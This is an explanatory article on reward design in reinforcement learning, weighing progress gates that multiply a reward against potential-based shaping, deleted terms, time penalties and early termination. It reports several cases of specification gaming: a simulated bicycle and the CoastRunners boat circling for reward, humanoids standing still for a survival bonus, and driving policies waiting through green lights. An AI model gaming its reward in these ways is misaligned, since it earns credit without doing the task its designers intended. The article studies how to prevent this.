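# Multiplying a Reward by a Progress Measure: How It Stops Stalling and Circling, and How It Fails

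## How agents get paid for going nowhere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent earns more reward. Engineers use the method to make legged robots walk, to drive cars in simulation and to train language models. In each case somebody has to write the reward function, the formula that sets what earns reward and how much. The agent learns to do what the formula rewards, and sometimes it earns reward for speed, posture or good form while making no progress on the task. One remedy is a progress gate, a factor that multiplies the reward and falls to zero when progress stops.

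Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step of delay. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching a humanoid robot to climb and vault, gives the standard objective, which is for the policy to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 if it comes one step later and about 0.37 if it comes a hundred steps later. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Small, steady rewards can therefore produce a large return, which causes most of the problems described below.

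### Adding terms together

To walk well, a robot must move at the right speed, stay upright and avoid jerking its joints. Designers usually write a reward term for each requirement, give each a weight, and add them up. *SSR* (2026), another humanoid paper, is typical. Its locomotion reward includes terms for matching the commanded speed (weight 1.0), matching the commanded turning rate (0.8), holding the body level (0.5), keeping the torso at its target height (0.4) and not rocking (0.25). It also subtracts penalties for abrupt actions and fast joint movements.

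Each of these terms adds to the reward independently of the others. A robot that stands upright and motionless at the right height receives the last three in full, for a reward of 1.15 out of a possible 2.95. If the command is "straight ahead", the robot also matches the commanded turning rate of zero, which raises its reward to 1.95, about two thirds of the maximum.

This need not be a serious problem. A robot that walks well collects all five terms, so the best policy under the sum still walks. The size of the reward for standing still also matters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives simulated cars a small reward at every step for pointing along the road, which a parked car collects as easily as a moving one. But this reward is at most 0.0000625 per step, while reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, so a car would have to stay parked for 4,000 steps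 to match one waypoint. Many additive rewards probably reward standing still in similar ways without anyone noticing.

The reward fails when its easy terms add up to more than the hard one over a whole episode. It can also fail when the hard term would add more in the end, but every path towards it first lowers the total. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) illustrates the second, less obvious case. It trains a simulated one-legged hopper with a reward of 1 for every step on which it stays up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, up to a target of 1. A fall ends the episode. Leaving aside the smaller terms for torque and knee posture, balancing on the spot gives 1 per step and hopping at the target speed gives 2.

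With γ = 0.99, for example, a hopper that balances indefinitely has a return of 100, and one that hops at full speed indefinitely has a return of 200. But a beginner that tries to hop falls over. If it falls after 30 steps at full speed, its return is about 52, and if it lasts 50 steps, its return is about 79. It has to stay up for 69 steps at full speed before hopping earns more than standing still. So once an agent has learned to balance, nearly everything it tries on the way to hopping earns less than balancing, and training pushes it back to standing still.

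### Three early cases

The best-known early example of these failures involves a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated rider to balance and then steer to a goal. Balancing alone was hard. In an article for the Danish magazine *KVANT*, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) describes an agent that received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It could twist the handlebars or shift its weight, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it learned how to balance.

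A punishment for falling contains no information about where to go, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no punishment for riding away from it. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their account of the first experiments, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm observed, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

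Suppose, for illustration, that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres, half of every lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres nearer and the other half takes it 60 metres back. Each lap therefore earns about 60 for no net progress. Riding straight to a goal 600 metres away earns 600 and then ends, whereas the agent can earn 600 in ten laps and keep circling. If future rewards are discounted only slightly, circling earns more. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs in added rewards to the use of rewards that do not come from a potential, which is a score for each state whose rises and falls cancel around a loop.

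Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the second case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). Most people who play the game try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

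OpenAI's boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally, so longer training would not have cured the circling. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later used the boat to illustrate its title, which means meeting the letter of an objective without the outcome its designer intended. It treats the targets as a shaping reward (extra reward along the way to make a task easier to learn) that changed which policy was best. In OpenAI's account, the targets were simply how the game kept score. That makes the case more awkward for designers,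 because the team had not added a clumsy bonus but had trusted the game's existing score.

The bicycle and the boat were both moving the whole time, so a reward for speed would have rewarded them for circling, and the boat's reward would have been fairly high. In the third case, stalling, the agent instead collects its reward while staying in place.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) tests a simple training method on simulated walkers. The method randomly changes a policy's parameters, tries each change and its opposite, and moves towards whichever got more reward. Four of the standard walking tasks gave a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step on which the body had not fallen over. For the humanoid, the bonus was 5. A humanoid that stood still for the full 1,000 steps therefore got 5,000, minus a small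 penalty for effort, and if it fell forward at the end it got slightly more than 5,000.

The method found policies that kept the simulated bodies standing still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues judged these policies to be local optima, meaning that every small change makes them worse even though much better policies exist. Their explanation is the same as for the hopper: the bonus discourages policies that fall early, but the search has to pass through such policies to discover walking. They suspected that the benchmark's designers had included the bonus to help policies whose actions are partly random, and which therefore always keep moving. Their own policies had no such randomness and could stand perfectly still.

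The bonus also made algorithms harder to compare. Researchers often counted how many episodes each algorithm needed to reach a set return on the humanoid task. One published comparison set that return at 2,500, which a motionless humanoid easily exceeds, and another set it at 5,280, only a little above what a motionless humanoid earns. Mania and colleagues considered neither figure meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000.

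To fix this, they subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it for evaluation, so that their results stayed comparable with other people's. Standing still then earned a slightly negative reward during training. The same method now found humanoid policies with average returns above 11,500 on the original reward, more than twice what standing still had earned. Across a hundred random starting points, some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion.

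### The gate

Deleting a term is a good fix when nobody needs the term. The survival bonus was expendable, because a walker that falls stops earning anyway. A designer who wants an upright robot or a comfortable ride cannot throw out posture and comfort in the same way, and the swirling humanoids suggest what can happen when little in the reward concerns form. A gate keeps the terms and makes them conditional:

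r = g × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the ordinary reward terms, and g is the gate, a number normally between 0 and 1 that rises with some progress measure. A progress measure tracks how far the agent has advanced on the task, or how directly it is advancing. The gate multiplies the sum of the reward terms, so their total is zero when there is no progress (g = 0), even if the agent's posture is good, and unchanged when progress is full (g = 1).

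With such a gate on the one-legged hopper, where g is forward speed as a fraction of the target, balancing on the spot earns 0 × 1 = 0 on every step. Hopping at full speed still earns 2 per step. The clumsy lunge that ended in a fall after 30 steps still has a return of 52, but the return from balancing has dropped from 100 to 0, so the agent now does better to repeat and improve the lunge. The drawback is that an agent that cannot yet move at all earns nothing from any term, and so has little to learn from.

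The formula above is a whole-reward gate, because every positive term sits inside the bracket. People also use the word for something weaker, a factor on a single term:

r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + g × b

where b is one added bonus. This is a bonus-only gate, and it leaves r₁ to rₙ payable to an agent that does nothing. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), which trains one policy to get fallen humanoids of different builds back on their feet, has a gate of this type. Its reward is a sum of five terms, and the one for a vertical torso switches on only once the head has risen above a height of 0.4, on a scale where the target is 1.0. The stated reason is that rewarding posture earlier might impede exploration, which is a sensible use of a gate but has nothing to do with stalling. Three other terms pay for slow joints, steady actions and an absence of self-collision. The paper describes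 them as small penalties, yet each is a positive number that reaches its maximum when the robot lies still. Together they pay a motionless robot on the floor up to 0.25 per step, against 2.25 for one standing perfectly. The gap is wide enough that the leak may well be harmless, but the gate does nothing to close it.

Writing g in front of a bracket takes a minute. Choosing what goes into g, and into the bracket, takes longer, and a designer has to settle roughly the following, in this order:

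1. What to multiply: the whole sum, or only one bonus.
2. Whether a gate is the right tool at all. Sometimes it is enough to delete the offending term, as Mania and colleagues did, or to correct it.
3. Which progress measure to use. Speed would have let the boat through, and a bicycle on a circle really is approaching its goal for half of every lap.
4. How steeply g should rise. A hard gate jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and a soft gate climbs continuously. Either can have a floor, a minimum above zero that leaves a beginner something to learn from at the cost of some pay for idling.
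5. Where to put the penalties. Inside the bracket, a penalty shrinks along with everything else when progress stops.
6. How to handle episodes that can end early, and pauses that the task requires, such as a car's wait at a red light.
7. What to count as progress when there is no distance to measure. A language model working on a proof covers no ground, so the measure has to come from some check on the work itself.
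8. How to test the result, before training and while it runs, with something other than the return. A humanoid could pass the 2,500 mark without taking a step.

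## Gating the whole reward or only a bonus

In a constructed example with invented numbers, one simulated car drives forward along its route, one spins in tight circles at full speed, and one stands parked. At each step a car can earn up to 1 for speed, up to 1 for smooth handling, and a bonus of 0.5 multiplied by a progress factor g.

| Per step | Forward driver | Spinner | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
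| Speed term | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Smoothness term | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Progress factor g | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward, bonus-only gate** | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| **Reward, whole-reward gate** | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |

If the gate multiplies only the bonus, the forward driver earns 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.75. The spinner gets no bonus but still earns 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.90, so training favours spinning. If the gate multiplies the whole reward, the forward driver earns 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 1.62 and the other two cars earn nothing.

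Gating only the bonus gives the car a reason to drive, but it can still earn the rest of the reward by spinning. This mistake is easy to make because the bonus works as intended, in that only a car that makes progress receives it.

### How large the bonus would have to be

Let U_idle be the most an agent can earn from the ungated terms while making no progress, and let U_task be what it earns from them while doing the task. A bonus-only gate fails whenever

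U_idle > U_task + g × b

In the example, idling scores higher because 1.90 is greater than 1.30 + 0.45. For the task to score higher, the bonus b has to exceed (U_idle − U_task)/g, which is about 0.67 here. A bonus of 0.7 would be enough, giving 1.93 for the task and 1.90 for idling.

Raising the bonus sometimes fixes the problem, but the designer has to know U_idle in advance, and training often turns up idle behaviour that nobody thought of. The bonus also has to be large enough that even a beginner's hesitant driving earns more than spinning. For a beginner with a speed term of 0.3, a smoothness term of 0.4 and g = 0.3, the bonus would have to exceed (1.90 − 0.70)/0.3 = 4.0.

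A bonus of that size makes smoothness matter too little. The skilled driver would now earn 4.9 per step, of which smoothness contributes 0.7, so it would lose at most 14 percent of its reward however jerkily it drove. With the whole-reward gate and the original bonus, it would lose 39 percent for the same jerkiness, and the beginner already earns more than the spinner, at 0.36 per step compared with zero.

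Episode length also matters, as it did for the circling bicycle. Suppose the forward driver arrives after 200 steps and stops collecting reward, while the spinner spins for 1,000. The spinner then collects 1,900 before discounting, and the bonus would have to exceed 9.1 for driving to the destination to earn more. With the whole-reward gate, the forward driver collects 324 and the spinner collects 0.

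A whole-reward gate doesn't require this arithmetic, but g must be zero, or close to it, for an idle agent. If an imprecise progress measure gave the spinner g = 0.05, the spinner would earn 0.12 per step, still far below 1.62. The bracket must also not turn negative, because an agent would then earn more by standing still, which yields zero.

Every positive term also has to be inside the bracket. If the designer leaves smoothness outside, perhaps because it seems harmless, the parked car again earns 1.0 per step. The skilled driver still earns more, at 1.69, but the beginner earns only 0.64 and would earn more by parking.

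Gating the whole reward also changes which improvement raises the agent's reward most. Under the bonus-only gate, the beginner gains 0.10 by raising its smoothness by 0.1 and only 0.05 by raising g by 0.1, so it has twice as much incentive to improve its smoothness as its progress. Under the whole-reward gate, the same increase in smoothness adds only 0.03, while the increase in g adds 0.12. The gain from smoothness then grows as g rises.

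*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses this property to train a robot to travel to a target and then work on it with an arm. Its reward multiplies a term for the arm's pose by a term for the position of the base. Far from the target, almost all of the learning signal comes through the base term. Close to the target, the base term levels off and the signal comes through the pose term instead. The robot therefore learns to move first and manipulate second, without a programmed switch between the two stages.

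### A driving score with a progress gate

Most published rewards for self-driving add their terms together, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But a well-known score for judging driving planners has a whole-reward gate. It belongs to nuPlan (2023), a simulator and benchmark built from recordings of human driving, in which each test scenario lasts up to 15 seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the score for a scenario as follows:

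score = (product of four multipliers) × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 4 × speed-limit compliance + 2 × comfort) / 16

Each of the four terms in the weighted average runs from 0 to 1. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the car never comes within 0.95 seconds of a projected crash. Three of the multipliers concern at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving into oncoming traffic. The fourth, "making progress", is either 0 or 1. (nuPlan's own summary table prints a weight of 5 beside driving direction, but the text around it treats driving direction as a multiplier, as Dauner and colleagues do.)

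A parked car stays within the speed limit, doesn't jolt its passengers and, if other traffic avoids it, has no near-collisions. It gets full marks on those three terms and zero for progress, so its weighted average is (5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 11/16, or about 0.69. The progress multiplier reduces that score to 0.

The documentation gives the multiplier's exact definition. It compares the distance the car covered along the route with the distance covered by the expert, meaning the human driver in the recording:

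ratio = min(1, max(car's progress, 0.1 m) / max(expert's progress, 0.1 m))

The multiplier is 1 if this ratio is above 0.2 and 0 if it is below. If the expert drove 100 metres, a stationary car has a ratio of 0.001 and scores 0, and a car must cover more than 20 metres to score anything. But if the expert sat at a red light and crept forward 0.4 metres, a stationary car has a ratio of 0.25, so its multiplier is 1. The two floors of 0.1 metres let a car wait where the expert also waited.

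This is a hard gate with a low threshold, so it stops the car from parking but does little to stop it from driving too slowly. A car that covers 21 percent of the expert's distance, with full marks on every other measure, scores 0.75. Covering the remaining 79 percent adds only 0.25.

Some planners do fail the progress test. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. One of them, GC-PGP, which learns by imitating human drivers, failed the test in about 10 percent of scenarios when the other traffic replayed the recordings, and in about 14 percent when the traffic reacted to it. Without the multiplier, each of those scenarios could have earned up to three quarters of the full score.

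The dependence on an expert limits where designers can use this gate. Dauner and colleagues describe a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, that generates fifteen candidate trajectories, simulates them and picks the one with the highest score. Its internal score closely follows nuPlan's but omits the progress multiplier, because there is no way to know on the road how far a human would have driven. Instead, it measures each candidate's progress against the best candidate that commits none of the serious infractions. The omission probably does little harm to PDM-Closed, because when the fifteen include a safe trajectory that makes progress, it outscores one that stands still. An agent in training has no such list and has to learn to drive while its early attempts still go badly.

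### Progress as the only source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues built a training reward on a similar principle. They worked mainly in CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator, on routes with other traffic and staged hazards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts their approach with the usual practice of optimising many added terms. Their formula is

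r = RC × Πp − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the current time step. Πp is the product of several soft penalty factors for faults such as speeding, leaving the lane centre or braking uncomfortably hard. Each factor is between 0 and 1, where 1 means no fault. Serious infractions, such as collisions, end the episode. T is a final deduction of 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for anything else.

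On a 1-kilometre route, for example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so RC = 0.08 for that step. If the car is 4 km/h over the limit, the speeding factor is 0.5 and the reward drops to 0.04. If it is also about to hit something, another factor of 0.5 lowers the reward to 0.02. A stationary car has RC = 0, so it gets no reward even if the ride is comfortable.

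This goes further than the whole-reward gate in the three-car example, which multiplies a sum of positive terms. Here the car earns nothing for comfort or lane-keeping themselves, but loses progress reward if it neglects them. Applying this design to the example would mean dropping the speed term and using smoothness as a factor, which gives the forward driver 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the other two cars 0.

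Jaeger and colleagues give three principles behind the design:

1. The total reward is finite. A route contains only 100 percent of completion, so no behaviour can earn reward indefinitely.
2. The reward specifies what the car should achieve, not how. It uses no hand-written driving rules to calculate an ideal speed or position.
3. The policy that earns the most reward should also be the one that does best on the benchmark's metric.

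They compared it with the reward of Roach, an earlier and widely used planner for CARLA. Roach's reward sums terms for how closely the car matches a desired speed, position and orientation, which are calculated by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash.

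Jaeger and colleagues show one policy stationary at a green light after about 2 million samples (steps of experience). In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this. But even a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 once past it, presumably because slowing down improved its chance of getting a red light.

The main comparison is between mini-batch sizes. PPO, the algorithm that trained both planners, collects a batch of driving experience and then updates the policy several times, each time using a portion of the batch called a mini-batch. Larger mini-batches make it practical to collect data on many simulators at once. The figures below are driving scores, which multiply route completion by a penalty for infractions and have a maximum of 100. Each is an average over five training runs, given with the standard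 deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the smaller mini-batch, Roach's additive reward did better than the CaRL reward by 13 points. Its detailed hints about speed and position help an agent learn, and the CaRL reward lacks them. With the larger mini-batch, performance under Roach's reward collapsed. On many routes the car did not drive, which earned good position and orientation rewards but a poor speed reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a larger mini-batch averages out the randomness in the updates, which might otherwise knock a policy out of a local optimum. They did not test this hypothesis.

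Increasing the training data for a modified version of CaRL from 10 million to 300 million samples, and the mini-batch from 1,024 to 16,384, raised the driving score from 31 to 64. This was well ahead of the other reinforcement-learning planners but below the 73 scored by a rule-based planner with inside information about the staged hazards.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from multiplying, because the two rewards differ in several other ways. Only Roach's reward depends on hand-written rules. CaRL's reward stops at a total of 100, while Roach's has no fixed total. Roach also ends the episode if the car strays 3.5 metres from a lane that a route planner picked in advance, while CaRL allows 30 metres.

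Adding the reward terms made it possible for the car to wait at green lights, but so did a rule that gave full reward for standing still at a red light. A designer could have changed that rule and kept the sum, so the effect of adding the terms is hard to isolate. The gap between CaRL's score of 64 and the 22 that Roach scored with its original settings is even harder to interpret, because that version of Roach was trained on 10 million samples, with different training settings and a narrower view of the road.

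### Where adding worked better

The reward needed changes when Jaeger and colleagues moved it to nuPlan. There, a training scene runs for a fixed 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. A car that has finished can earn no more progress, so it has no reason to avoid a crash in the remaining time. Planners trained this way drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The fix was a survival bonus:

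r* = (1 − s) × r + s × 100/N

N is the number of steps in a scene (150), and s is the share of the total that goes to survival (set to 0.6). Each step then earns 0.4 for survival plus 0.4 times the ordinary reward.

The survival bonus is not multiplied by progress, so a car can still earn reward without moving. If it stays still and survives all 15 seconds, it collects 60 out of 100. Suppose another car drives at a steady pace that would just complete the route, but crashes partway. Ignoring discounting and the small deduction for the crash, it collects 100 times the fraction of the scene that it survived, so it has to last more than 9 seconds to earn more than the parked car. The same incentive kept simulated humanoids standing still. The nuPlan cars seem to have avoided this problem, since they completed 94 percent of their routes in replayed traffic. One likely reason is that each car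 starts at the recorded human driver's speed, and so is already moving.

In a second variant, Jaeger and colleagues took time-to-collision, comfort and speed-limit compliance out of the product and added them to route completion, in the same 5:5:4:2 ratio as nuPlan's score. They also doubled the training data to 1 billion samples. The score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in replayed traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in reactive traffic. The comfort score improved most, from 89 to 97 in replayed traffic. The extra data may explain part of the gain, but part probably reflects their third principle, since the new reward weighted comfort against progress in the same ratio as the metric.

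In this variant, a car that does not drive can still collect the speed, comfort and time-to-collision rewards in full, the same 11/16 as before. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nuPlan mostly hides the problem, because cars start at speed and a stationary car risks being hit by replayed traffic. That risk may be smaller than it sounds, because their nuPlan training rules ignore collisions while the car is stationary. In CARLA, where nothing hides the problem, preliminary experiments with this reward gave worse driving. They attribute this to the local optimum of not driving, and they do not recommend the reward in general.

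This is the nearest they come to isolating the effect of multiplication, because the additive variant keeps many of the same ingredients and mainly changes how they combine. They give no figures for the CARLA runs, however. The evidence suggests that an additive reward can work better where something else keeps the agent moving, but is risky where the agent can settle into doing nothing.

### Comparisons that change less

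Better-controlled comparisons exist outside driving, although few include a progress factor. *Self-Harmony* (2025), which trains language models on maths problems without answer keys, compared a weighted sum of its reward components with their product. It scaled both rewards to a maximum of 1, matched the weights to each component's influence in the product, and kept every other setting the same. Learning was slightly faster early on with the product, but both versions finished at similar accuracy. So multiplication does not seem to help much by itself. The case for it is stronger where an agent can earn some of the reward terms without doing the task.

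Work on simulated robots is a closer parallel. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) argue that adding reward terms lets an agent neglect one objective and make up for it with another, whereas multiplying them works like a logical AND. They scale every term to between 0 and 1, add a small constant ε to each so that a single zero does not erase the information in the others, and take the geometric mean, which for K terms is the K-th root of their product.

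Even a small ε can raise the score considerably, because the cube root of a small positive number is much larger than the number itself. Without ε, the geometric mean of speed, smoothness and progress is 0.72 for the forward driver and 0 for the spinner. With ε = 0.01, the spinner's score rises to 0.21.

Mysore and colleagues developed the method for a racing drone. Every controller they trained could fly the real drone, whereas an earlier additive pipeline had produced one usable controller out of dozens. But they had also changed the controller's inputs and its training commands. To test multiplication separately, they trained agents on four standard simulated tasks with three algorithms, once with the additive reward and once with the product, and measured every agent on both. In 19 of the resulting 24 comparisons, the agents trained on the product varied less from run to run.

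Acrobot, in which an agent has to swing a two-part arm upright, gives the fairest comparison of the four tasks because the product and the sum used identical terms with no tuned weights. Two terms rewarded the parts of the arm for being near upright, and two rewarded them for moving slowly. Agents trained on the product scored higher on average with all three algorithms, even when Mysore and colleagues measured them by the sum. With one algorithm, SAC, agents trained on the product scored 736 on the sum, compared with 513 for agents trained on the sum itself. The agents trained on the sum got stuck in local optima. They may have been stalling, since an agent would receive both slowness terms in full for letting the arm hang motionless, but Mysore and colleagues do not describe what the stuck agents did.

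Two of the tasks, Half Cheetah and Ant, do include progress. Both involve simulated animals that have to run, and one factor is the distance moved forward in each step. The others cover electricity use, joints pushed to their limits and whether the body has fallen. A sum lets an agent stall to do better on the other factors, but it also lets an agent neglect those factors to make progress, which is what happened on Half Cheetah. Agents trained with PPO on the sum scored 1,875 on the additive measure, against 1,435 for agents trained on the product, but they did so by using more power and forcing their joints to the limit. On the multiplicative measure they did slightly worse, with 602 against 644.

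The product did worst on Ant. SAC agents trained on the sum averaged 1,300 on the additive measure, while those trained on the product got stuck early and averaged −138. When Mysore and colleagues then trained SAC on the scaled progress term alone, the agents still failed to learn. The fault therefore lay in the progress term, and a designer would have to fix it before using it to gate anything else.

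## When a gate is the right remedy and when another is

The best-known alternative to a gate is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer keeps the original reward and adds a term to it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the agent acts and s′ is the state after. Φ is the potential, or score, of a state, such as the number of metres the agent has advanced towards its goal.

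Suppose first that γ = 1. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, … sₙ₋₁ and returns to s₀ collects

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for any Φ. A bicycle that gained 60 on the near half of each lap would lose 60 on the far half.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that, with γ below 1, the shaping terms over a path of T steps sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If episodes can end, every terminal state must have a potential of zero.

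Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. The method is still in use. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to predict how far a robot has got through a task and adds the discounted change in that prediction to the robot's reward. *ProCredit* (2026) uses similar differences for software agents.

### What shaping cannot repair

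This guarantee is a drawback when the original reward is wrong. Without the bonus, the spinner in the three-car example earns 1.90 per step and the forward driver earns 1.30. If both continue indefinitely with γ = 0.99, their returns are 190 and 130. Any bounded potential adds the same number to both, so the spinner's return stays 60 higher. A whole-reward gate changes the spinner's return to 0 and the forward driver's to 117.

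OpenAI's boat had the same problem. Circling already scored more than finishing, so it would still have scored more after adding a potential based on distance around the course.

A designer can therefore start by asking what the best policy under the current reward would do. If that policy would do the task, the agent is only having trouble finding it, and shaping is the safer choice. If it would circle, the designer needs a remedy that changes which policy is best.

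Even when the original reward is right, shaping can slow learning down. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to a goal 600 metres away, and γ = 0.99. A parked agent then receives 0.99 × (−600) + 600 = 6 at every step. Over unlimited time, the discounted total is 600, the same as shaping gives an agent that reaches the goal. The theorem still holds, but an untrained agent that receives 6 per step for doing nothing has little reason to explore. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, saw this in a small grid world, where an agent with a shaped reward learned far more slowly than one that simply lost 1 per step.

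### What a gate does to a correct reward

A gate has the opposite risk, because it can change the best policy when the original reward was right. Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. Route A goes round a building site and has a reward of 10 because it is safer. Route B goes straight through the site and has a reward of 7. Route A leads away from the destination for part of the way, so its gate is 0.5, while B's is 1. Multiplying by the gates changes the rewards to 5 and 7, so the robot learns to drive through the building site. With B's gate at 1, this happens whenever A's gate is below 0.7.

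Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which changes to a reward keep all policies in the same order in a given environment. There are three, which a designer can combine:

- potential-based shaping
- multiplying every reward by the same positive constant
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

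A gate also multiplies the reward, but its factor varies from state to state. It multiplied route A's reward by 0.5 and route B's by 1, which no single constant can do.

More changes are allowed if only the best policy has to stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. A new reward R₂ has the same best actions as the old one if, and only if, there is some value ψ(s) for each state such that

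E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every action a. The two sides must be equal for every action that was best before and for no others. E is the average over the states that might follow. The delivery robot's gate fails this test. If each route pays out at once and nothing follows, equality for A requires ψ = 5 at the junction, but B now pays 7.

Some gates leave the best policy unchanged, but this usually depends on the environment, so the designer cannot tell from the formula alone. The easy case is when no reward term is negative and g = 1 at every step of the best policy, because the gate then preserves that policy's return and cannot raise any other's. Designers should therefore aim for a progress measure that keeps g at 1 throughout correct behaviour, including any necessary detours.

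Skalse and colleagues add that training often stops short of the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. A gate changes that order by design. It makes most sense when the reward must include posture or comfort terms, the agent could idle in more ways than anyone can list, and the designer has a trustworthy progress measure.

### Deleting a term, charging for time and ending the episode

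Some simpler remedies change only a line or two of the reward or training code. The table below applies them to the car example, again without the bonus or discounting. The forward driver arrives after 200 steps, which ends the episode, and the spinner spins for 1,000. A third car drives like the forward driver but crashes after 10 steps, which also ends the episode. The potential is the distance covered along the route, set to zero when the episode ends.

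| Remedy | Forward driver | Spinner | Early crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 1,900 | 13 |
| Potential-based shaping | 260 | 1,900 | 13 |
| Delete the speed term | 140 | 900 | 7 |
| Charge 2.5 per step | −240 | −600 | −12 |
| End after 50 steps without progress | 260 | 95 | 13 |
| Whole-reward gate | 234 | 0 | 11.7 |

**Deleting a term** fails here because the spinner also collects the smoothness term. It works when one term causes the trouble and isn't needed. Mania and colleagues could delete the survival bonus for their simulated walkers, but deleting it hurt in another study. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested each policy without the bonus. The bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With 0, the agent had too much trouble discovering a basic gait, and with 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the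 rest of the reward. The two studies used different training algorithms, which may explain why they disagree. A designer should probably try a smaller weight before removing a term.

**A per-step penalty** above 2.05 ranks the forward driver above the spinner, but only because arriving ends the episode. In a task that never ends, a penalty of 2.5 per step with γ = 0.99 is the same as potential-based shaping with Φ = 250 in every state, since 0.99 × 250 − 250 = −2.5, so it can't change which policy is best.

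When episodes can end, the time penalty gives the early crash the highest return of the three. To correct this, the designer would have to add a reward of more than 228 for arriving, or a penalty of that size for crashing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias, in which an agent whose rewards are all negative tends to end the episode as soon as it can, even without completing the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the reverse, in which an agent with only positive rewards keeps collecting them and never attempts the task. A time penalty suits tasks that have a definite end, where finishing quickly matters and the agent has no easier way to end the episode.

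**Ending the episode when progress stops** limits the spinner to 95 and leaves the other terms untouched. Jaeger and colleagues similarly ended episodes after serious infractions. But the agent gets no practice recovering from long stalls, and it may learn to creep forward just often enough to reset the counter. If its rewards are mostly negative, it can stall to end the episode and avoid further penalties. Termination works best when the agent has nothing more to learn from a stalled episode and the task requires no long waits.

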